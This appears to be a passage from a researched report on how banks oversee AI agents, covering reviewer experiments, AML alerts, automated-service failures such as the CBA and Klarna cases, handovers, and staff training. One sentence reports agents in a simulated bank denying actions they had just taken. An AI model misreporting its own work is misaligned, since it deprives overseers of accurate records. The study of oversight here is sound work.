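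The officers' loans earned an average of 13,153 yuan each, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan on the AI's terms, but the officers reduced the profit on about 43% of the loans. The average gain came mainly from lending larger amounts, so it is weak evidence that officers spot bad borrowers.

The estimate assumes that the borrowers would have defaulted just as often on the AI's terms. It is hard to know whether this is true, especially because the AI had recommended refusing about 61% of these loans. The company had no records of refused applications, so the study could not count good borrowers whom the officers turned away.

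Chen and colleagues found that officers added more value when their notes contained information the AI lacked, such as a family's willingness to help with repayments or the reason for a lawsuit. They added less when they came from the same town as the borrower or had approved fewer loans than their colleagues. They also added less during peak hours and around holidays, when they were probably tired. The same was true when they asked again for figures the AI had already processed, which the researchers treat as a sign of algorithm aversion. One officer told them, "with more than ten years of experience, we have better judgement than the model".

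The losses linked to fatigue and aversion ranged from about 0.2% to 1.5% of the loan amount, while the officers' average gain over the AI was about 0.2%. Even the smallest of these losses could therefore cancel the benefit of human review.

A reviewer who spends six minutes on each of the agents' cases will probably do worse than these officers. The officers learned things in a half-hour conversation that the AI could not know. A reviewer who reads only the file the agents compiled lacks that information, and is also exposed to targets and tiredness. Similarly, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that an AI's predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but information about the patient's context did.

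*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports the most encouraging result. In its field experiment, loan evaluators working with an algorithm made better decisions than either did alone. The amount of disagreement affected the quality of decisions, but more disagreement did not always improve them.

Lu, who works at Arizona State University, explained in the university's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that the gain came from a few cases in which evaluators corrected a specific mistake. Evaluators did best when the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict each other or the case. Their corrections reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing risky approvals.

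Of the credit experiments, this one is closest to what a bank hopes to get from review, and it fits Kowalczyk's refusal well. An evaluator might stop at a contradiction such as an income of £840 next to a monthly rent of £1,100. But these evaluators were looking at the signals behind a score, whereas agents write a connected account of a case. If the agent writing the case smooths over a contradiction, it removes the cue that the evaluators relied on.

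*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with one of Germany's largest savings banks. Bankers received an AI's advice on investing in personal loans and had the final say over what customers saw. They changed the advice significantly, but its average quality stayed the same. Their involvement had a greater effect on how customers viewed the advice.

Customers at the bank's branches then followed the advice more closely when they knew a banker had been involved, especially for riskier investments. They followed it just as closely when the researchers labelled the same advice as the banker's alone. A further online experiment suggested that the banker's presence raised customers' emotional trust but did not change their view of the advice's quality. The advice was sound, so customers ended up better off. The same trust would have made poor advice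 more harmful, so a bank that tells customers "a person has checked this" should know what errors the check finds.

### Money-laundering alerts

Recent studies of AI in AML work measure whether analysts like the output and how much time it saves, but not whether analysts notice when it is wrong.

*Co-Investigator AI* (2025) asked six experienced investigators at a large financial technology company to rate AI-drafted reports of suspicious activity. By their own estimates, the drafts scored 70% for completeness, or up to 87% for some types of crime, and 61% for time saved. The investigators knew they were judging drafts, so they were looking for gaps. An investigator with 40 other reports to file might not notice the same gaps.

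The system in *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) looks for money mules, people who move stolen money through their accounts. A language model explains each alert to a team of three analysts. In a month of live operation, the system raised 302 alerts with a yield of 89%, compared with 211 a month and 61% for the older system of fixed rules. The analysts said the explanations made it easier to work through the alerts and included warning signs they might not normally monitor.

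The improvement is large, but the yield may partly reflect the explanations. If analysts read a persuasive argument that an alert is genuine before they judge it, their agreement is not independent evidence. The comparison would be stronger if some analysts had judged the same alerts without the explanations. The yield also leaves out mules that the system never flagged.

Workload limits how far either study applies to a large retail bank. The three analysts each handled about 100 alerts in the month, or roughly five per working day, while the staffing example for agents' escalations assumed 60 cases per reviewer per day. Analysts with five alerts a day have little reason to develop alert fatigue, and reviewers with 60 cases could have a very different experience.

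Neither study tested the step that worries compliance staff most, in which a person agrees to an agent's proposal to close an alert. An analyst reviewing a suspicious alert can look for the crime it describes, but an analyst reviewing a dismissal has to look for something the agent says isn't there, when more than 95% of alerts are false anyway. These studies give banks no direct evidence that people catch wrongful dismissals.

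### Checking the work of language-model agents

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) is closer to the review of agents' cases. It reports three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer to answer questions. In the first, participants saw the usual display, a long list of the agent's steps with summaries in between, and missed small errors that had a large effect on the answer.

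The second study tested three alternative designs. Focusing on the agent's steps gave people useful context, but it could also lead them to trust the result too much. A long record of sensible actions looks like proof of care, even when one action rested on a wrong assumption.

For the third study, the researchers built a display that stated what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. The extra speed would make each review cheaper for a bank. But a bank could be misled if it evaluated a review screen by asking reviewers whether it helped them catch errors, because these participants would probably have said yes.

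The participants checked answers to questions, so the studies do not show how trained bank staff would review customers' files. Bank staff know what a tenancy agreement should look like and may recognise a wrong one quickly. They also see hundreds of similar files, which could make them better at spotting oddities or more likely to skim. The experiment still suggests that a detailed log and a tidy screen are poor substitutes for measuring what reviewers catch.

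### What improves review

Showing reviewers more of the evidence has the best support. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, a field experiment with a large Asian microloan company, Lu and Zhang (2025) found that evaluators made significantly better decisions when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations. The combination led them to reconsider cases and reduced gender bias. Wang and colleagues also varied how much information evaluators had and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons. According to Lu, showing the reasons did not greatly increase disagreement but made overrides more selective.

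Explanations can also persuade people to accept a mistake. Whether they help or mislead probably depends on what they let the reader check. A reviewer who sees income at the top of a list of factors behind a refusal has a reason to look at the payslip, but may simply agree with a fluent paragraph concluding that the customer can't afford the loan.

A stricter version shows the evidence first and hides the recommendation until the reviewer has recorded a view. The argument for this is strong, since a reviewer who hasn't seen the agent's answer can't copy it. The two microloan experiments don't settle whether it works, because they varied the amount of information and the explanations but not the order. It also takes longer, because the reviewer has to decide every case properly. A bank could limit it to a random tenth of the queue and compare the results with ordinary reviews.

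Reviewers may also need evidence from outside the case on the screen. For example, a permitted change of address can be the first step in an account theft. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) offers a useful way to test screens for this problem. Each of its 80 volunteers approved or denied agents' actions using one of four displays. Two displays contained the same facts, one as a log in time order and the other organised around the actions' combined effect. A bank that copies this design can tell whether its reviewers need more information or a better arrangement of what they have.

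A bank can measure reviewers' catch rate directly by planting known errors in their queue. This helps with mistakes such as a wrongly dismissed sanctions hit, which nobody would otherwise report to the bank. Airport software similarly adds images of weapons to the X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the screener reacts. The bank's software must remove the planted cases before any decision on them takes effect.

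In the staffing example, 25 reviewers checked 1,500 cases a day. If 1% of those cases were planted, the team would see 100 of them in seven working days. If it caught 60, the true catch rate would probably be between 50% and 70%, which is above the break-even rate of 37.5%. A single reviewer would take about nine months to see 100 planted cases, so the method is good for judging a team or a new screen but poor for ranking individuals.

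Planting errors may help reviewers as well as measure them, because people tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare. If 2% of cases contain errors and the bank plants errors in another 2%, reviewers encounter errors twice as often and have more reason to look for them. Real errors from past complaints make the best test cases. The test also needs clean cases, because otherwise it would reward reviewers who object to everything.

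Rewards have had mixed results. In July 2024 the Chinese lender began to judge its officers explicitly on the quality of the loans they approved, including defaults, as well as the number. Chen and colleagues found that the officers then made better use of what they learned from applicants, and that personal connections and pressure to hit targets did less harm. But algorithm aversion and fatigue did more harm. One possible reason is that officers who answered for defaults trusted their own judgement more and worked harder on each case. Banks that change the incentive should therefore change the workload too.

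A bonus for good overrides also needs a definition of "good". Paying for every override would encourage needless ones, and paying only for errors caught would ignore the correct decisions that a reviewer wrongly overturns. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) suggests a cheaper option, giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. This would address the complaint of professionals interviewed by the Joint Research Centre, who never found out whether they had been right.

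A second reviewer helps only with errors that the first one missed. In the earlier example, the first reviewer misses eight errors in 1,000 cases. A second who works independently and also catches 60% would find about five of them, which saves about £1,900 at £400 per error. The 1,000 extra reviews cost £3,000, so a second review of every case saves money only if an error costs more than about £625. That threshold is higher if the second reviewer can see that a colleague has already approved the case, because they are then more likely to approve it too.

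Banks could get more from a second reviewer by having them check the overrides. Gaudeul and colleagues suggest checks on overriding as one way to improve oversight, because their participants used overrides partly to favour the applicants they preferred. For the distrustful reviewer, checking 65 overrides would cost about £195 and could restore many of the 49 correct decisions. None of the credit experiments tried this, so the saving is only a calculated estimate.

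The experiments support the Financial Stability Board's advice to investigate both constant approval and constant override. Professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study lost money by disagreeing with the AI too much, while Dell'Acqua's recruiters did worse by trusting it too much.

A bank could check a reviewer by asking an experienced colleague to decide 100 of the reviewer's past cases, 50 approvals and 50 overrides, from the original documents without seeing the agents' or the reviewer's decisions. If the colleague repeatedly agrees with the agents on the overrides, the reviewer needs help. If the colleague agrees with the reviewer on the overrides, and other reviewers are rejecting the same kind of case, the agent owner should change the agents' instructions.

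## What happens to customers when automated service fails?

When automated service fails, customers can lose time, money or trust in the bank, and much depends on how soon a person takes over. The experiments on human reviewers measured whether decisions were right, but not whether customers could reach anyone, paid a bill on time or gave up. The evidence on these outcomes comes from two well-known reversals, some good experiments in debt collection and a few weaker surveys.

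### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA), the country's biggest bank, announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The bank said it was getting 2,000 fewer calls a week, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*. A spokesperson told Cyber Daily that the technology was making it easier and faster for customers to get help (*CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash*, 2025).

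Call centre staff disputed the bank's account. In the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*, members reported that calls were rising and managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union called that account an "outright lie", according to National Technology News' *CommBank reverses plans to replace call centre roles with AI*, and took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

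On 21 August CBA reversed the job cuts. Its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", a spokesperson said in techpartner.news' *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*. The bank apologised to the 45 employees and let them choose between keeping their jobs, moving within the bank and leaving. It also began reviewing how it makes such decisions. The bank did not mention call volumes in that statement, but it conceded that workloads had increased, according to an Australian Financial Review report relayed in *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025).

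The original plan looks doubtful even if the bank's figure of 2,000 fewer calls a week is correct. At 15 minutes each, those calls would take 500 hours, the work of about 17 people who each spend 30 hours a week on the phone. The bank may have counted other savings, but the drop in calls alone would not have freed 45 people.

One possible reason the bank believed calls were falling while its staff worked overtime is that it counted every call that ended with the bot as a call saved. A customer who hung up in frustration and rang again would then count as a saved call while also adding to the queue. Calls may also have risen for reasons unrelated to the bot. The news reports don't give waiting times before and after, so the case is only indirect evidence of harm to customers. It is better evidence that the people answering the phones can notice a problem before management does. If the bank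 had cut the jobs at once, fewer of those people would have been there to notice.

### Klarna's partial return to people

Klarna, a Swedish payments company best known for letting shoppers pay later, went much further with automation than CBA. Its AI assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month in early 2024, about two-thirds of its customer service chats, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. Klarna claimed the assistant did the work of 700 agents, and its headcount fell from 3,800 to 2,000, Gizmodo reported. Sebastian Siemiatkowski, the chief executive, attributed the fall to attrition, not layoffs.

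In May 2025 Siemiatkowski admitted to Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost and ended up with lower quality. The company began testing a pool of remote staff who choose when to work, and hoped they would eventually replace the few thousand agents it hired through outsourcing firms. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* also reports that Klarna promised customers would always be able to reach a person.

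Many headlines exaggerated this as a retreat from AI. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Klarna was still "very much" AI-first, and apart from the freelance agents the company was still not replacing employees who left. Customers had never been limited to the assistant, because several thousand human agents had stayed in place throughout, according to heise online's *After AI offensive*. Sacra reports that by early 2026 Klarna estimated the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time agents, more than before the supposed retreat.

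CBA kept 45 employees whose jobs it had planned to cut, while Klarna kept its automation and changed how it staffed the rest of the service. Klarna's admission that a saving made service worse is useful because chief executives rarely volunteer this, but it came without figures for quality. According to Sacra, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, has also described human support as a VIP service. If that means better access for the best customers, it is hard to reconcile with the promise that anyone can reach a person.

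### When people take over from an AI debt collector

The evidence from debt collection is much firmer. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied a large Chinese online lender (not a bank) where people and AI both call borrowers who have missed a payment. The AI sorted borrowers' replies into seven types and answered from a script in an obviously synthetic voice. The cases date from 2021 and 2022, and today's agents are far more flexible.

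The lender normally left debts with no more than 300 yuan (about $42) of outstanding principal to AI callers, while people took over slightly larger ones by the sixth day. This allowed a comparison of borrowers just above and just below the line, who were otherwise much alike. A second comparison came from a randomised experiment on larger debts. Each month, the lender drew a random sample of borrowers who were late for the second time. People called half of them from the start, and AI called the other half for four days before people took over.

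The table shows how much less the lender collected when it used AI, in percentage points of the overdue amount, with later payments discounted.

| Time since the payment was due | AI kept the case (small debts) | People took over on day 6 (larger debts) |
|---|---|---|
| Day 2, when the calls start | 4 | 9 |
| Day 30 | 9 | 0.8 |
| One year | 5 | 0.7 |

The 4 points in the first column understate the AI's early weakness, because AI also made the first calls on about 80% of the debts just above the line. In the randomised experiment, the gap peaked at 12 points on day 5 and fell to 2 points by day 10. Human callers therefore closed most of the gap quickly, but 0.7 points remained after a year of further human calls. Borrowers whom AI called first were also 2.3 points more likely to miss their next monthly payment and 1.3 points more likely to miss the twelfth.

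Choi and colleagues tested whether any weak start has lasting effects by looking at borrowers whose first call came on a weekend or from an inexperienced employee. These borrowers also paid less at first, but they caught up, mostly within days. The test isn't conclusive, because these callers still did far better than the AI, and a person as ineffective as the AI might also have done lasting harm.

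Borrowers did not hang up on the AI any faster than on a person, but their conversations with it were shorter, and the rate of promises to pay was 21 percentage points lower. They were also less likely to keep a promise made to the AI, possibly because people feel little obligation to a machine. Even with the savings on wages, AI was less cost-effective than people except on small debts, where it matched them. This comparison excludes the costs of developing the software and of recruiting and training staff.

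The lender measures success by repayment, which doesn't show whether borrowers were better off. Part of the human callers' advantage came from calling "emergency contacts", typically the borrower's parents or colleagues. After the lender stopped early calls to these contacts in April 2022, AI's shortfall over the first days shrank from 13.3 to 9.4 points. But a borrower who keeps missing payments builds up fees and may lose access to credit.

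When borrowers said they couldn't pay, one of the AI's scripted replies was to suggest that they borrow from family or friends, which is worrying for a retail bank. A bank that cares about its customers would instead pass these calls to someone who can pause or reduce the payments.

### Customers who get stuck

A survey of 2,000 UK adults in April 2026 gives a rough idea of how often digital and AI banking tools fail people. *How AI-powered banking tools are failing vulnerable customers* (2026), published by the Payments Association, a trade body, classed 59% of them as vulnerable under the FCA's broad definition, which covers poor health, events such as bereavement or job loss, little money to fall back on, and limited financial or digital skills. Among vulnerable adults, 17% had left a banking or payment task unfinished because a digital or AI tool did not work for them, compared with 5%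 of other adults. The share was 10% for people with one of the four problems and 42% for people with all four.

Some customers had ordinary circumstances that did not fit the system. One respondent said that AI had blocked an application because of a registered power of attorney, the legal authority to act for someone else. Others described a chatbot that kept misunderstanding them and did not put them through to a person. Vulnerable customers most often asked for easier access to a person, which 39% chose. Adults under 35 reported the most failures and those over 65 the fewest, probably because younger people use the tools more. The survey was online, however, so it missed older people who avoid the internet.

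The Association also reports that 14% of vulnerable customers with a failed task suffered a financial impact, such as a missed payment, compared with 1.5% of non-vulnerable customers. The two percentages almost certainly have different denominators, because only about 41 non-vulnerable respondents had a failed task, and 1.5% of 41 is less than one person. If the 1.5% refers to all non-vulnerable respondents, the comparable figure for vulnerable respondents is about 2.4%, which leaves a much smaller gap.

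Customers often get stuck when a payment is blocked. The Paypers' *Study: banking chatbots resolve blocked payments 11% of the time* reports a survey by Decta, a payments company, of 1,162 people who had experienced this. Most first tried to chat with a person, but 76.3% had dealt with a chatbot by the end. Chatbots resolved 11.4% of cases. Of the people they served, half went on to a human agent and 14.9% never got a resolution. The low success rate may partly reflect caution, because banks have good reason not to let a chatbot release a payment that looks like fraud. It is harder to excuse leaving customers without any resolution. Chatbot suppliers often report "deflection", the share of contacts that never reach staff, without checking whether the problem was solved, so a customer who gives up counts as a success.

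In one of the FCA's October 2026 examples of good practice, a firm kept a live list of signs of vulnerability, which its chatbot used to flag customers who might need a human adviser, as The Paypers reports. The examples of poor practice include automated journeys that firms launched without enough testing, and tools that excluded vulnerable customers by default. A bank might exclude these customers with good intentions, but this would leave the people who most need help with fewer ways to get it.

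The regulator also criticised firms that relied on language models to spot vulnerable customers without adequate testing, according to Lewis Silkin. A customer who writes "my husband always dealt with this" may be recently widowed, or may just dislike paperwork. A model might pick up the hint where a keyword list would not, but a bank can't know how often it does until it tests the model on real messages from customers whose circumstances it knows.

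### How a good handover works

Suppose Maria Kowalczyk tries to pay her £1,100 rent at 5 p.m. on the day it is due. Her landlord has sent new bank details, and an AI agent reasonably blocks the payment because a sudden change of details is a common sign of fraud. Kowalczyk opens the chat, but neither she nor the chatbot can show that the new account is genuine, so a person needs to review the case soon.

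Her deadline is one of several signals that should make an agent stop and hand over the conversation. The waits below are suggestions that a bank would have to adjust to its own staffing.

| Signal | What the customer might write | Longest reasonable wait |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud in progress | "Your security team is on my other phone" | None |
| A deadline | "My rent is due tonight" | Short enough to leave time to act |
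| Illness, bereavement or money trouble | "I can't cope with these letters" | A few minutes |
| A failed answer | The same question for the second time | A few minutes |
| A request for a person | "Can I talk to someone?" | A few minutes, or a booked call |
| A disputed decision | "That isn't what I earn" | A named reviewer and a date |

The bank should start timing when the customer first signals that she needs a person. If timing starts only when the chatbot begins the transfer, the bank's figures will leave out the twenty minutes Kowalczyk spends rephrasing her question. If nobody is on duty, the agent should tell her so and book a call before midnight, and the bank should keep the case open until someone has dealt with it.

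The employee who takes over needs Kowalczyk's own words, the blocked payment, the rule that stopped it, the time it is due, and anything the agent has already told Kowalczyk. A summary by the agent saves time, but the log of its actions should come with it, because agents in Huyut's simulated bank sometimes denied what they had just done. The employee also needs the authority to release the payment after checking the new details with the landlord on a phone number Kowalczyk already had. If the employee lacks that authority, Kowalczyk has to wait again for someone who has it.

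When a case is handed over, the record should also include any special needs the customer has. In a review of payments firms, the FCA found that some recorded customers' vulnerability poorly and shared too little of this information between stages of the service, according to Legal 500's *Consumer Duty And Vulnerable Customers* (2026). Customers then have to explain a bereavement or an illness again to each new adviser.

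*What connects broccoli, AI and good practice?* (Stevens, 2026) describes a handover that went well. Stevens works for Money and Mental Health, a British charity that tests banks' services. A tester told a bank's chatbot that mental health problems were affecting their spending, and within about a minute the chatbot passed them to an adviser. The adviser suggested a specialist team that worked by phone. When the tester said they weren't comfortable on the phone, the adviser transferred them to the specialists in the same chat, and the tester didn't have to repeat their story.

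This was a single test, at a bank that had worked with the charity for years, and Stevens chose it as an example of excellent service. Typical handovers are probably worse. In one FCA example, a firm had improved its live chat, but advisers still passed customers from one to another. Stevens also thinks the chat routing the FCA praises probably relies on keyword recognition and similar methods that contact centres have used for over a decade. If so, a bank can send customers to the right place without a sophisticated agent, though it still needs enough staff to help them.

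### Contesting a decision

A British customer who thinks a decision is wrong normally complains to the bank first. If that fails, the customer can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free, weighs the evidence from both sides and can order compensation, as Which?'s *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'* explains. The FCA wants customers to understand when a firm is using AI and what they can do if something goes wrong.

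A useful first stage would be a review of Kowalczyk's refused loan by an employee who had no part in the refusal, reads the payslip before the agents' conclusion, and can grant the loan. An agent could sort complaints by urgency, but it shouldn't be able to reject one, because it might repeat the mistake that caused the complaint. National Law Review reports that one firm used AI to improve the wording of its complaint replies and tested them on a sample of consumers, who found them clearer. This is good practice, but it doesn't show whether the decisions in the replies are right.

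Ombudsman figures show that banks often wrongly reject fraud complaints. In one year, the ombudsman decided 34% of 3,372 fraud cases about the digital bank Monzo in the customer's favour, according to Eastern Eye's *Monzo wrongly rejected over 1,000 fraud complaints last year, data suggests*. The rates were 33% at NatWest and 32% at HSBC. The figures don't separate decisions by software from decisions by staff, so they can't show whether automation makes banks' refusals worse. They also cover only customers who went to the ombudsman, so they don't show that a third of all refusals are mistaken.

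Complaint totals are becoming harder to interpret because customers now use AI to write to the financial ombudsman. LBC's *Cost of living and AI behind rising complaints, says financial ombudsman* reports that the service expects 228,600 new complaints this financial year, 15% more than it budgeted for, and attributes part of the rise to AI. Some people who would once have given up may now get a fair hearing, but others send long submissions citing invented laws, which delay everyone's cases. A bank can't assume that its agent is to blame if complaints rise after launch, or that the agent is causing no problems if they stay level.

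### Harms that nobody reports

The CBA case became public because a union fought it before a tribunal, and the Klarna case because a chief executive talked to a reporter. Other banks could have had similar problems without anyone outside knowing. Banks also have little reason to announce a chatbot that works tolerably well. Cases like these can help explain how automated service fails, but not how often it fails or whether it fails more often than staff do.

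Many customers never complain when automated service fails them. Suppose a chatbot handles 10,000 conversations a month and 7,000 end without a transfer to staff, which the bank reports as 70% deflection. If a tenth of those 7,000 customers gave up with their problem unsolved, and one in 50 of those 700 complains, the bank receives 14 complaints. Calling a random 300 of the 7,000 would reveal about 30 failures if everyone answered, more than twice as many as the month's complaints.

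Wrongful approvals produce even fewer complaints. The FCA fined Monzo £21 million for weak financial-crime controls, which had let people register accounts at addresses such as 10 Downing Street and Buckingham Palace. Victims of any fraud that followed probably would not have known which control had failed.

A bank could measure the harm to its own customers by sending a small random share of them straight to a person, as the Chinese lender did. It could then compare the two groups' missed payments, repeat calls and closed accounts, with separate results for vulnerable customers. The comparison should run for at least a year, because the lender's borrowers who were first called by AI were still missing more payments 12 months later.

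## What must staff be able to do, and how do banks train them?

Staff who oversee AI agents have to know the banking task well enough to tell a right answer from one that only sounds right. Most of the AI training that banks describe in public covers other skills, such as using the bank's new tools, and few banks mention teaching staff to find an agent's mistakes. Agents are also taking over the casework from which today's reviewers learned to judge cases.

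### Skills by role

A reviewer has to notice errors even when the file contains no contradiction. Suppose a loan applicant's payslip shows £2,600, and the agents record an income of £2,600 a month and recommend refusing the loan. An experienced lending officer sees that the payslip covers four weeks. The applicant gets 13 payments a year, or about £2,817 a month, and may qualify for the loan. A reviewer who knew a lot about AI but little about payslips would probably approve the refusal.

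Reviewers also need to read an agent's log well enough to follow the order of events. Suppose the document reader records Maria Kowalczyk's surname as "Kowalczuk" and corrects it when she sends a better photo. The finished file shows the right name and a clean sanctions search. But the log shows the search at 10:02 and the correction at 10:05, so the agents screened the wrong name and never repeated the search. A reviewer who habitually compares the two times can spot this without knowing how to program.

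To judge when to trust an agent, staff mostly need to know which steps tend to fail. An agent that looks up a company by its registration number will almost always find the right one, but an agent that searches by name can confuse two firms called Kestrel Services. A reviewer with three minutes for the file should use them to check the name match. Typical failures can change with each new model, so reviewers also need to hear what errors their colleagues have caught recently.

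The agent owner writes or approves the agents' procedures, and has to spot where an agent could interpret them differently from a clerk. "Check that the proof of address is recent" works for a clerk, who can ask a colleague what counts as recent. The owner might instead tell an agent to accept a tenancy agreement that names the applicant, has both signatures and is still in force, and otherwise to ask for a bank statement. If the customer has neither, the agent should send the case to an officer. Without that last instruction, it may keep asking a customer who lives with relatives for a document that doesn't exist.

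A tester tries to make the agent fail. To test the rule on tenancy agreements, a good tester would make three copies of a genuine agreement, remove a signature from one, change the tenant's name on another and give the third an end date in the past. The tester should write down the right action for each copy before running the agent, because the agent's explanation may make a wrong answer sound reasonable.

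A risk officer needs to judge what evidence can prove. Suppose the head of lending wants to stop checking refusals of small loans because reviewers corrected none of the last 1,000. The agents may be very accurate, or the reviewers may have stopped checking carefully. The officer should ask someone to rework 100 of the refusals from the payslips, and must be willing to delay a senior colleague's plan until this is done.

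A senior manager needs the least technical knowledge, but has to make sure staff can stop the agents without fear of blame. Suppose a reviewer finds five misread payslips from one payroll company in a morning and pauses the loan agents. Customers wait two days, the department misses its target, and the five errors turn out to be a coincidence. If the manager criticises the reviewer, colleagues will hesitate to pause the agents next time. The manager should decide beforehand who may pause which agents, and have staff rehearse a pause so that nobody does it for the first time in an emergency.

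### What banks teach

Citi has rolled out AI training for more than 175,000 employees, American Banker reports. The course adjusts its difficulty as it assesses what each person knows, so a developer and a branch cashier can take the same one. It is general training in AI, like the programmes at TD and Citizens. BNY coaches the people who check its payments agent, which is closer to training in oversight.

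| Bank | Who | What they learn | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citi | More than 175,000 employees | General AI, at a level that adapts to each person | The number of employees it covers |
| TD | Contact centre staff | The new search tool, which the bank began explaining months before launch | 80% used the tool in its first month |
| Citizens | Employees adjusting to its AI tools | New ways of working, partly through video tutorials made with generative AI | None |
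| BNY | Reviewers of its payments agent | Recalibration, after they sent back correct work | None |

The published results measure how many people a course reached or how many used a tool. None of the four banks reports how long its training lasts or any measure of whether staff became better at finding errors. BNY coached staff in response to needless rejections, and a bank that coaches only against those may also discourage justified ones.

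The general programmes are partly meant to win staff over. Jo Jagadish, who runs TD's digital banking and contact centres, said the bank's months of preparation were a way of "creating excitement". Excitement helps when staff aren't using a tool, but it is less useful for reviewers, who may leave the training more willing to accept what the AI agents propose.

Oversight training would consist mostly of practice cases. Trainees would decide a mix of correct files and files with real errors, then find out what they had missed. Warning people about a risk is a weak substitute for this practice. In the European Commission's experiment with lenders and recruiters, a warning that the AI might lead them to discriminate gave little protection.

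No bank appears to have published evidence that training improves error detection, but a laboratory experiment offers some support. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 participants ran a simulated industrial plant with the help of software that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses during training later checked the software's advice more thoroughly, though the training did not completely eliminate inadequate checking. The experiment was small and used no language model, but it suggests that reviewers should see agents make mistakes during training.

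A bank could run a better test on its own staff fairly cheaply. In the staffing example, 25 reviewers check 1,500 cases a day, of which 15 contain planted errors. The bank could train a random half of the reviewers and compare the share of planted errors each half catches. If training raised the catch rate from 60% to 75%, the bank would need about 150 planted errors in each half to be reasonably sure of detecting the difference. That would take about 20 working days, or somewhat longer if reviewers differ a lot. The bank could then train the other half.

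### What the rules require

The Financial Stability Board's June draft covers training under organisational adaptability, the fourth of its 12 voluntary practices. It suggests basic training to help all staff recognise automation errors, automation bias and unusual model behaviour. It also suggests oversight training for the board and senior management, and specialist expertise for developers, validators, risk managers, auditors and compliance teams. The specialist list omits the operations staff who review cases, so a bank that followed it literally could give the auditor of its KYC team more training than the people who decide on the files.

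More practically, the Board's draft suggests feeding incidents, near-misses and test results back into staff training. Within days of Kowalczyk's complaint, for example, her bank could show every lending reviewer her payslip and the £840 the agent read. According to DIGIT, the practice in the final report still includes continuously updating capabilities.

In Singapore, the part of the MAS guidelines on capabilities applies from October 2028. The law firm Hogan Lovells summarised the draft as requiring banks to ensure the competence and proper conduct of people who develop or deploy AI, through recruitment, training and regular reviews. *MAS Consults on Proposed Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, a summary of the draft by the law firm Bird & Bird, refers to "adequate" people, skills and training. Neither summary gives a number of training hours or a test that staff must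 pass.

Banks that want more detail sooner can use a voluntary handbook that MAS released in March 2026, which has a section on building the necessary capabilities, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that MAS also plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance agents require. A bank that designs its staff training on agents now may therefore have to revise it before the 2028 deadline.

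The European Union has a binding duty on staff AI literacy, which lawmakers softened in July 2026. Article 4 of the AI Act used to require organisations to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI were sufficiently AI-literate. The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), now requires them only to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, and they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Lawmakers said the stricter duty did not suit every kind of organisation and added to the compliance burden, particularly for smaller enterprises.

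Large banks could have met the stricter duty more easily than a small shop. Even the softened version requires a bank to take account of what its staff already know, how it uses the AI and whom the AI affects. It also covers outsiders who operate AI on the bank's behalf, so a bank that moves its review work to a contractor must include the contractor's staff.

According to *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, organisations don't need external certificates, standardised courses or an AI officer. It adds that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if harm results. The regulator recommends recording the type, content and length of training and who took part. It also outlines three optional stages of training: the basics of data and AI, the systems the organisation uses and their risks, and role-specific training. Citi's course,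 as described, sounds mostly like the first stage, but a reviewer needs the third.

The stricter Article 26 will also apply for staff who oversee credit scoring, while a clerk who reviews sanctions hits will probably fall only under Article 4.

### Losing the ability to check

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation leaves the operator to step in only when something unusual happens. That requires more skill than the routine work did, but the operator gets less practice. DIGIT lists workforce deskilling among the risks in the Financial Stability Board's final report.

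The best-known recent evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres who perform colonoscopies, which are camera examinations of the bowel. The centres had introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen, but the doctors still did some examinations without it. In those examinations, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before the centres adopted the AI.

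The study compared two periods and had no control group, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. But the doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience is an unlikely explanation. A bank could look for the same effect by giving reviewers some cases without the agents' conclusions and tracking their accuracy on those cases over a year.

For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software developers, most of them junior, to complete a task with a Python library that was new to them. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the developers with AI scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the part of the job closest to reviewing. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

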